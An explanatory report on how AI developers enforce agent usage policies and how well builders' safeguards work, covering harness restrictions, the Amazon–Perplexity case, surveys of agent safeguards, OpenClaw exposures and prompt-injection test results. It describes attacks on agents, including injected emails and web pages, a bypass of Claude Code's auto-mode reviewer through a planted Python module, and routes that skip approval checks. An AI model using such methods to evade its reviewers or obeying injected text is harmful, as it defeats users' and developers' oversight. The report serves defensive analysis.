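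Anthropic's Boris Cherny gave capacity as the reason. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes him saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Decoder also concluded that flat prices don't suit constant agent use. The stated reason was therefore partly technical, since computing capacity is limited, but mainly commercial. Safety is an unlikely motive, because customers could still run the same agent with the same permissions if they paid through the API or bought extra usage.

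Anthropic soon softened its position. In May it announced separate credits for outside agents, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. It paused that change on 15 June, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* said that outside apps still drew on subscription limits for the time being. In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to several plans.

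Builders still face a stricter rule than individuals. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* bars them from offering a Claude login in their own products or sending requests through their users' subscriptions, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce the rule without notice.

The episode suggests that a developer can act quickly against a type of harness when it can recognise that harness in the traffic and has a financial reason to look. The same method would be harder to use for safety. A developer could admit only harnesses that it had checked for an approval step, but a builder could imitate an approved one, as the outside tools imitated Claude Code. The mistaken bans also show that automatic enforcement can hit innocent customers, which is a good reason not to make the penalties too harsh.

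### Amazon's suit over Perplexity's shopping agent

An agent can also break the rules of a website that has no contract with the model's developer. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon had told Perplexity beforehand that it didn't authorise this. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon had trouble enforcing the ban because Perplexity declined to have the assistant send a line of text identifying itself, which would have let Amazon block it. Websites, like model developers, therefore depend on the builder to say what its software is doing.

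Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon an injunction that would have temporarily barred the tool from its site (Sheridan, Brooks et al., 2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August.

The appeals court's reasoning depended on which computer contacted Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the customer's computer communicates directly with Amazon, so the court held that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity was therefore unlikely to have broken either law.

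Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents that enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September, but the case continues (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The decision is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the judges disclaimed any general rule for agents and left other kinds of claim open. The judges also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. So Amazon can enforce its rules against its own customers, for instance by closing their accounts, although it has an obvious reason not to, since it would lose their business.

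A different design might also change the result. Cooley warns of more legal risk for agents that don't go through the user's computer. These would include many agents that run in a hosted browser, where a company's own servers connect to the website. Hosting gives a company more control over an agent, but this ruling suggests it may also make the company easier to sue.

The model's developer would find it very difficult to enforce websites' rules. It can't keep track of the terms of every small website, or tell whether a site has given a particular builder permission, though it might recognise Amazon's pages in the screenshots and know that Amazon objects to shopping agents. Website operators know their own rules and have the strongest motive to enforce them, so they will probably keep doing most of the enforcement, provided they can tell an agent from a person.

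### When it pays a builder to comply

Economists' standard model of deterrence gives a rough idea of how much enforcement a policy needs. A builder who cares only about money complies when

*p* × *S* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a sanction in a given year, *S* is what the sanction would cost and *C* is the yearly cost of complying. The chance *p* is the product of the four steps, each taken as the chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded.

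The numbers here are illustrative. The bookkeeping company gives tax advice to the owners of its 2,000 clients four times a year, and a qualified person needs six minutes to review each piece of advice. That makes 800 hours, or $60,000 a year at $75 an hour. Losing access to Claude would cost the company $400,000 in lost clients and hurried engineering work. It should therefore pay for the reviews if the chance of losing access is above 15% a year.

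Suppose there is a 60% chance that Anthropic's systems examine the relevant traffic. Since the traffic doesn't show whether an accountant saw the advice, the chance of recognising the breach is only 5%. Anthropic then has a 95% chance of identifying the company, which has an ordinary account in its own name, and a 50% chance of cutting it off instead of sending a warning. The company's overall chance of being cut off is therefore about 1.4%. The expected sanction is $5,700, and the company saves more than $54,000 a year by skipping the reviews.

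Harsher penalties won't easily close a gap this large. At a 1.4% chance of being sanctioned, the sanction would have to cost about $4.2 million, which may be more than the company is worth. Raising the recognition rate from 5% to 50% would help far more, because the expected sanction would then be $57,000, almost enough to deter a breach.

Anthropic could improve recognition by asking for evidence that isn't in the traffic. It might pick one in five such builders each year and ask for records of 20 reviews, with the reviewer's name and the time of each. If these audits always exposed a missing review, and Anthropic cut off half of the companies it caught, the audits alone would make *p* about 10%. A dishonest company could forge the records, but that is a much bigger step than leaving out a review.

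The company also has its own reasons to comply. If the reviews prevented $45,000 a year in refunds and complaints, their net cost would be only $15,000, and a 3.75% chance of a sanction would be enough to make complying worthwhile. The audits would then be more than sufficient, though the original 1.4% chance would still be too low. However, the company acts on the chance it perceives, not the actual one, and published bans of spies and fraudsters probably don't make a bookkeeping firm expect a sanction.

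A ban would cost the company less if it could switch to another supplier. If its harness already works with a second developer's model and moving would cost $40,000 in all, a ban can cost it at most $40,000. With reviews at $60,000, the company would do better to skip them and accept the ban, even if Anthropic were certain to catch it. At the net cost of $15,000, reviews would be worth doing only if the chance of a sanction were above 37.5%.

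Switching developers wouldn't necessarily free the company from the duty, since OpenAI has its own rule on licensed advice. But the new developer would have to detect the breach from scratch. If the company instead ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers, the model's developer would have no API traffic to monitor and no account to close. The company would have to pay for the servers and perhaps accept a weaker model. Axios reported that some users were considering locally run models after the April restriction, although they wanted to avoid usage limits rather than safety rules.

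Some deliberate violators already switch between models. The platform behind the chikungunya research sent more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic also saw researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese developer, give up on extracting Fable's hacking skills and turn to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. These groups lose little from a ban because they can replace a fraudulent account cheaply.

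Competition also limits what developers will demand of honest customers. When a customer leaves over a strict rule, the developer loses revenue and can no longer see that customer's traffic. Anthropic's retreat on data retention is probably an example. Willing notes that it followed OpenAI's adoption of zero retention, so customers who disliked Anthropic's 30-day rule could switch to OpenAI.

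## Whether builders follow the advice

Developers rarely find out that a builder has left out a sandbox or a review step, so builders who take these precautions mostly do so for their own reasons. Most builders seem to take at least some precautions. Approval controls are common in the agents that researchers have studied, sandboxes are less common, and testing for prompt injection is rare. But no study cited here measures how many builders comply with a usage policy. The closest evidence comes from API traffic, builders' own accounts, published documents and source code.

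### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

The largest study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Its researchers could not read the traffic for privacy reasons, so Claude classified each call from its context, including the builder's instructions and the conversation so far.

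Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and that 73% had a person in the loop in some way. It judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

Claude infers from text which safeguards exist, and it can be wrong in either direction. If Claude reads in the invoice agent's instructions that the bookkeeper approves every payment, it may count that as a safeguard even though the harness never pauses for approval. If the harness checks each payment against a payee list but Claude receives no information about the check, Claude will miss that safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges that some safeguards lie outside the context Claude can observe, and that a person may review an agent's work later in the builder's own software.

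Claude also tends to overestimate human involvement. When Anthropic's researchers checked the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Transcripts often contain text by someone who isn't steering the agent, such as the fraudster's email to the importer. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Even when a person did take part, they may only have set the task without reviewing any action.

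The sample also counts calls, not agents, so it gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose ten coding agents with safeguards make 720 calls each, and ninety other agents without safeguards make 20 each. Then 80% of calls come from agents with safeguards, even though only 10% of agents have them. Real traffic is probably much less lopsided, but software engineering accounted for nearly half of Anthropic's sample.

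People were involved less often in harder tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

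Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, so it had to judge each request in isolation. In the invoice fraud, the change to the chair maker's account number would have looked like an ordinary, reversible edit, and the payment would have looked like one to a known supplier.

### What builders say they do

Builders can describe the parts of their systems that API traffic doesn't show. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about agents in production or a pilot.

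Most of these agents had limited autonomy. Among the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that investigated software failures could only read production systems and write bug reports for engineers.

The teams told Pan and colleagues that they put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they expected design choices such as read-only access to provide. A builder who mainly wants reliable results can therefore end up following much of the developers' advice without having read it. But this motive weakens as models improve. A company that kept a reviewer to catch the model's mistakes may drop the reviewer when the mistakes become rare, even though fraudulent emails would still arrive.

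A limit of ten steps is also less protective than it sounds. The invoice fraud takes only three: reading the email, changing the ledger and sending the payment. A bookkeeper who first checked after the tenth step would be too late to stop the payment.

All of this evidence is self-reported. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through agent-building events and their own professional networks, which probably favours capable and careful teams. They caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

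### What the AI Agent Index found

Companies also publish information about their agents' safeguards, though often very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025.

The Index started with 95 candidate agents. To qualify, an agent had to plan and act with limited supervision, have write access to a computer, and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available and usable without engineering skills. In addition, the agent had to attract wide public interest, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or belong to one of several AI safety and transparency initiatives. The invoice agent would not have qualified because it does only one kind of work, so the Index gives little direct information about small, specialised builders.

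| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documents a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Refers to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Discloses internal safety results | 5 |
| Provides information on third-party testing | 7 |

The 30 agents include some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and some from their customers. Staufer and colleagues found safety reports about the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from model developers, not from companies building on someone else's model.

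Almost all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The terms and documentation of three companies could therefore reach most of this market, although nine agents let customers choose between providers.

Some builders leave the recommended safeguards to their customers. Seven of the 13 business platforms in the Index described ways for customers to set up their own guardrails, but documented no sandboxing. These platforms also generally left it to customers to tell people that they were dealing with AI. Responsibility for a safeguard can pass from the model developer to the platform, and then to a business whose staff have never seen the developer's guidance.

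Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents. They recorded "none found" when they found no public information, and "none" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. This matters because companies may keep their security measures private. HubSpot, for example, had commissioned penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in) for its agents but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

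Missing information still leaves a customer worse off. An importer choosing between two bookkeeping agents can't consider a sandbox that the seller never mentions. Even a documented safeguard may not be active. HubSpot's agents asked for approval by default when someone set them up, but agents that started automatically could work in the background without approval.

### Safeguards in public code

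Source code gives firmer evidence because researchers can check it directly for the controls. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub.

At least 143 of the projects had approval or authorisation controls, 107 had sandboxing or another form of isolation, and 102 had permission rules. The first category includes programs that require a password-like token as well as programs that stop and ask a person, so the number of projects in which someone approves the agent's actions is well below 143.

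Controls often covered one route to an action but not another. In 123 projects, Dai and colleagues found a possible way for an agent to avoid a check by running in a different mode, such as an automatic one. They present these paths as places that need review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. The invoice agent would have such a path if its payment screen asked for confirmation during the day but an overnight job called the same payment function directly.

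The gap between advice and practice was widest in testing. Ordinary software tests existed in 137 projects, and 95 projects had tests related to security or safety, such as checking that a browser agent can't open a forbidden site. Only eight, about 5%, had the tests for prompt injection or similar attacks that OpenAI recommends to every builder. Some projects may run such tests privately. Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a control or test was present, not whether it worked.

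A control in an agent's code helps only if the people who run the agent use it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) covers 10,008 public code repositories that contained agent configuration files. Only 31 of them, about 0.3%, declared permissions in those files. The researchers call this result indicative, because the files have no standard way to express permissions and the researchers' software may have missed some. Users may also keep permission settings on their own computers. Even so, few projects seem to record their agents' permissions in a shared file.

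### How people use approval prompts

Anthropic has better data on Claude Code, because it runs that product and can follow a whole session. By default, Claude Code asks before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to more than 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, although the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

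Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, and it advises governments against requiring approval of every action. That conclusion is fair for programming, where someone can test the code before releasing it, but much less reassuring for payments, where an interruption may come after the bank has sent the money.

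Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115. Participants were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access and more reluctant about sensitive data and destructive actions. How closely they checked requests also depended on their trust in the agent and on time pressure. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. A harness that stopped asking the bookkeeper about new accounts after her fiftieth "yes" could therefore be relying on approvals she clicked without reading.

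### OpenClaw's defaults

Many people without a security team run OpenClaw, a powerful open-source agent harness that spread in early 2026. They install it on their own machines and connect it to a model, messaging apps, files and the command line. The person who installs it is usually both the builder and the end user, but someone else wrote the harness. It is therefore hard for many of them to apply developers' advice about checks in the code, except by changing settings.

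OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), as it stood on 15 January, said that no setup was "perfectly secure" and warned that the agent could run any command and send messages to anyone. It advised users to decide deliberately who could talk to the agent, where it could act and what it could access.

A later, undated version of OpenClaw's *Security* gives the defaults in detail.

| Precaution | Default | Stricter option |
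|---|---|---|
| Approval before running commands | Off | Ask every time, or block commands |
| Sandbox | Off | Run the tools, or the whole program, in a container |
| Connections to the control program | Same machine only, with authentication | Keep the default |
| Private messages from strangers | On most channels, the agent ignores them until the owner approves the sender | Accept only listed senders |

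These defaults limit who can reach the agent far more than they limit what it can do. Blocking strangers' messages doesn't help if the agent reads its owner's email, because the fraudster's text arrives as part of the owner's task. The maintainers give the same warning about emails and web pages, and recommend a sandbox for sensitive tools. But by default there is no sandbox, and the agent runs commands without asking first.

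The maintainers call the missing approval prompts "intentional UX", a deliberate design choice for an assistant with one trusted owner. They also close security reports that show a successful prompt injection but no way around the program's access rules or sandbox. This is a defensible way to sort bugs, but it leaves the owner responsible for limiting the damage.

OpenClaw includes a command that audits an installation for risky settings. Its automatic repair option restricts open group chats to listed people, tightens file permissions and hides sensitive data in logs. It doesn't turn on the sandbox or the approval prompts, so a user who sees the repairs succeed may feel safer than they are.

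The newer, shorter version of OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as "conservative" and says that users who keep them are in good shape. The defaults it names mostly concern network connections and incoming messages. It makes an exception for the ready-made container images, which accept connections from outside the machine, so users need to pair them with authentication. Someone who follows the general advice to use a container but misses this warning could expose the control program to a network.

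### Exposed installations and repairs

Many installations were reachable from the internet. ClawDocs' *Security Overview*, an apparently unofficial guide, puts the number at between 40,000 and more than 135,000 during one week around the start of February 2026. *ASTELD* (2026) reports more than 500,000 in late March. Over 15,000 of those, about 3%, were open to known attacks that let an outsider run code on the machine.

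Both sources repeat other people's counts, and the wide range suggests that the methods differed. An installation exposed to the internet may still be protected by a strong password. But the program was designed for a trusted local machine, and *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to badly configured containers, cloud hosting and users' own choices. Better defaults can help with badly configured containers, but they do little about a user who deliberately opens the program to the internet to reach it from a phone.

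Authentication seems to have improved. ClawDocs quotes the research firm Gartner as saying that OpenClaw "ships without authentication enforced by default". According to the later documentation, the control program refuses unauthenticated connections, and the setup process creates a token automatically.

The maintainers also had many flaws to fix. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. A coordinated audit produced the first 73, and another 150 followed in under two weeks while the maintainers were still merging fixes. Only 11 of the 470 concerned the agent's context, where prompt injection enters. Another 28 concerned the distribution of plugins and skills, which extend what the agent can do.

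An advisory describes a flaw in the software, so it doesn't show that a user ignored advice. Users' own reports come closer to showing that. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and found 162 that described concrete security concerns. One post described an exposed control program, a disabled sandbox, passwords in plain text and inadequate logs. People without problems rarely post about security, so these reports can't show how common such setups were.

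Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 suggestions from the comments, including isolation, limited permissions, human approval and network restrictions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recommend largely the same measures, so at least some of the community knew the standard advice, even if many users never applied it.

Akhond and colleagues confirmed 180 GitHub reports of concrete security problems, of which 137 were closed and 43 were still open. A closed report doesn't always mean the problem was fixed, because the maintainers close some kinds of report without taking action. A fix protects only the people who install the update.

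Criminals who search the internet for easy targets use prompt injection against OpenClaw deployments, among other methods, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse.

### Incidents and the advice that applied

A flaw that OpenClaw's maintainers patched in early 2026, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. No setting that Anthropic or OpenAI recommends would have removed the flaw, but running the whole program in a container or virtual machine, with few files and passwords inside, would have limited what the attacker could reach. Many of the people at risk probably hadn't done this, because sandboxing was optional in OpenClaw. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes how attackers who obtain an access token can take complete control of an installation, and reports that such risks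 have already led to real incidents.

In the same period, researchers found 341 malicious skills for OpenClaw, according to ClawDocs. The maintainers' advice to treat skills as trusted code would have helped only users who could judge the code or its source. A bookkeeper who installs a skill for reading invoices is unlikely to inspect it first. ClawDocs doesn't report how many people installed the malicious skills, so the harm could have been large or small.

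Perplexity's Comet, the browser agent in the Amazon case, had a different weakness. In 2025 security researchers showed that text on a web page could act as a command to Comet, and that specially made links could extract data from services connected to it. Following OpenAI's advice to ask the user before sending sensitive data would have given the user a chance to stop such a transfer. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet, unlike ChatGPT Agent, carried on without such approvals once a task had begun, and they found no documented sandbox. Perplexity knew about the problem, because it had published research on resisting prompt injection. The attacks were demonstrations, and Staufer and colleagues don't report that any customer lost data.

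In the clearest case of ignored advice with real victims, an AI company lost its API keys because it kept them in its evaluation sandbox, against OpenAI's advice. Asking builders only whether their agents run in a sandbox would not reveal this mistake, since the company did use one.

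## How well the safeguards work in developers' own agents and in customers' agents

To measure how often safeguards stop attacks, developers have tested their own products by attacking the same model with the safeguards on and off. Counting the safeguards that builders use doesn't measure this. Anthropic publishes the most detailed test results, so most of the numbers below are about Claude.

A fair comparison keeps the model fixed and changes what surrounds it. The original invoice agent gets roughly the model alone, since its email function appears to fall outside Anthropic's injection scan. An agent that uses Anthropic's computer tool also gets the scan. A finished product like Claude Code also has a harness, default permissions and often an automatic reviewer, all designed to work together.

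### One model with safeguards on and off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has the most useful set of tests. Anthropic published it in September and released Fable 5.2 in November, so the results are for the previous model. The percentages are shares of all attempts.

| Setting | Attempts | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
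| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a desktop | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing in Claude Cowork | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

The safeguard for coding and desktop work is a set of probes that scan tool results for planted instructions. The browser test also turned on auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action before it happens. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work.

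The attacker in the coding and desktop tests was Shade, a program from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. The probes cut the number of successful coding attacks by about 78%, whichever version of Shade made them. But one in eight attempts by the stronger version still worked, and it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task they will attack. That is true for someone emailing a furniture importer, but less so for someone attacking an agent that anyone can buy and experiment on at home.

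On the desktop, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, which left the probes almost nothing to improve.

The browser test comes closest to comparing a bare model with a finished product. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, and with auto mode none did. The attacks came from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to get past auto mode. Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 110 scenarios means the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.7% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

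Some of the remaining weakness came from another safeguard. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a possible hacking request, they pass it from Fable to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker and no probes, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were among these, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable would have resisted the others, since the classifiers may have sent the older model the most dangerous ones. A builder whose harness stops at a refusal instead of switching models would have avoided these successful attacks, but its agent would have left a lot of work unfinished.

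### Comparing developers

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Without safeguards designed for prompt injection, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. The rate was 4.1% when the model operated a desktop and 0.0% when it called tools. The 0.0% rate is encouraging for the invoice agent, which reads email through a function call. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

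These rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. The Decoder earlier reported 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. In the September results, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%. Rates from different system cards therefore aren't reliably comparable, even if the cards cite the same benchmark.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each, using the versions available in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode's protections off, the average success rate was 0.09%. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

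Unprotected Claude therefore did better than protected GPT-5.6 Sol, so a builder's choice of model may matter more than the protections a finished product adds. But Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated both its models and Auto-review. Trajectory Labs also connected both products to the browser through its own software, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

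### Why repeated attempts matter

A fraudster who fails can send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that the agent resists every time. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and a 63% chance in 100.

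Results for two older Claude models show how inaccurate the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a desktop without safeguards.

| Model | Success rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
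| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose a certain email always fools one invoice agent in 20 and never fools the other 19. Sending each agent one copy fools 5% of them, and so does sending each agent 100 copies. Fable 5.1's results have a similar pattern. With the probes on, the older coding attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, that rate would mean at least one success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 18.

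The formula can also predict too few successes if the attacker learns from each failure. For example, a fraudster who gets the reply "I can't change bank details without a signed letter" knows to forge a signed letter for the next attempt.

The lack of independence is more dangerous when many customers use the same agent. The bookkeeping company has 2,000 clients, all with the same model and harness. If a typical malicious email has a 0.1% chance of working, sending one to every client would succeed twice on average, but an email that fools one client's agent will probably fool many others. Most such emails might therefore cause no loss, while one might empty hundreds of accounts in a morning. A limit on the total that all clients together can pay to any newly added account would help, and only the bookkeeping company can impose it.

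### How the protection of browser agents improved

Early results for browser agents were much worse than current ones. After the first preview of its Chrome extension, Anthropic tested several models against an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. In these tests, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded with no added safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards therefore added very little to the model's own resistance.

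No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in a later test of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, but this result depended on auto mode. In the September tests, 2.09% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded when auto mode and the probes were both turned off. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 can't assume that the zero success rate applies to its product.

### How well people check an agent's actions

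Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. They evidently read some of what Claude shows them, since they reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

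Fatigue explains part of this. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Since they missed most of the commands even early on, making fewer requests would not have been enough.

In the same experiment, people caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have caused a great many interruptions.

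The importer's bookkeeper might do much better than the testers, who were working on a project that wasn't theirs and had to judge shell commands, which are hard to read. She would see a payee, an amount and two account numbers, and the money is her employer's. But trained professionals did so badly at a similar task that a company relying on her approval should occasionally test it with a fake request.

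Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have saved manual approval for riskier work.

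### How automatic approval works

In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks one, Claude tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions manually. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site, even if the user requests them. To carry out one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

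Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

OpenAI uses a sandbox to restrict where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, and Codex has to ask before going beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent can answer these requests in place of the user.

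According to OpenAI figures reported in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026), Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and 99.93% of all Codex's actions go ahead. If both figures describe the same traffic, only about 8% of actions needed a review, because the rest stayed inside the sandbox. A good sandbox can therefore prevent most approval requests. With Auto-review handling nearly all the others, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

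Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sandbox alone doesn't suit everyone because someone has to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host computer don't work well inside it. The invoice agent needs only a few tools, so its sandbox should be much easier to maintain than a programmer's.

### Error rates of the automatic reviewers

No single error rate describes either reviewer, because the results depend on what the testers counted as dangerous.

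| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Auto-review | Harmful actions by an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Prompt injections | 0.7% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks finding attacks that auto mode missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of its attacks secret for the second round, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the classifier to attacks Anthropic had already seen.

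The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The online shop's request to delete old test data is similar, because the agent must work out which data the owner means. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the test had 128 scenarios and that many risky changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files. If the importer's ledger were a file, replacing the chair maker's account number could have escaped review in the same way.

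Anthropic had previously reported that auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. The gap between 17% and 81% probably comes more from the difficulty of the cases than from an error by either side. A reviewer can recognise a command that wipes a disk without any information about the user's business, but it can't identify which of two databases is live without being told.

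Auto-review's 0.7% figure also needs careful interpretation. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of injections succeeded even with Auto-review on. Different attacks may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the system checks an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns. If the browser tool already has permission to submit a form, an injected instruction to submit one may never reach the reviewer.

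### Attacks on the developers' own products

In August 2026, soon after Anthropic made auto mode the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way past it that he said worked 80% of the time. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) describes how Claude Code downloads and unpacks an archive, then runs code that imports `base64`, a standard Python module. That import also loads the module `struct`, and Python picks up the attacker's `struct.py` from the unpacked archive instead of the genuine file. The command looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know what else is in the folder.

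The victim only had to ask Claude Code to summarise a web page. Anthropic responded that the product was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026). Willison notes that in a few cases Claude tried to stop the harmful code, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Rehberger's success doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' finding of zero successful attacks, because that test used a fixed set of attacks and his was new. But it shows that a perfect score on known attacks gives little assurance against new ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises users to keep working in isolated environments, which would limit what such code could reach.

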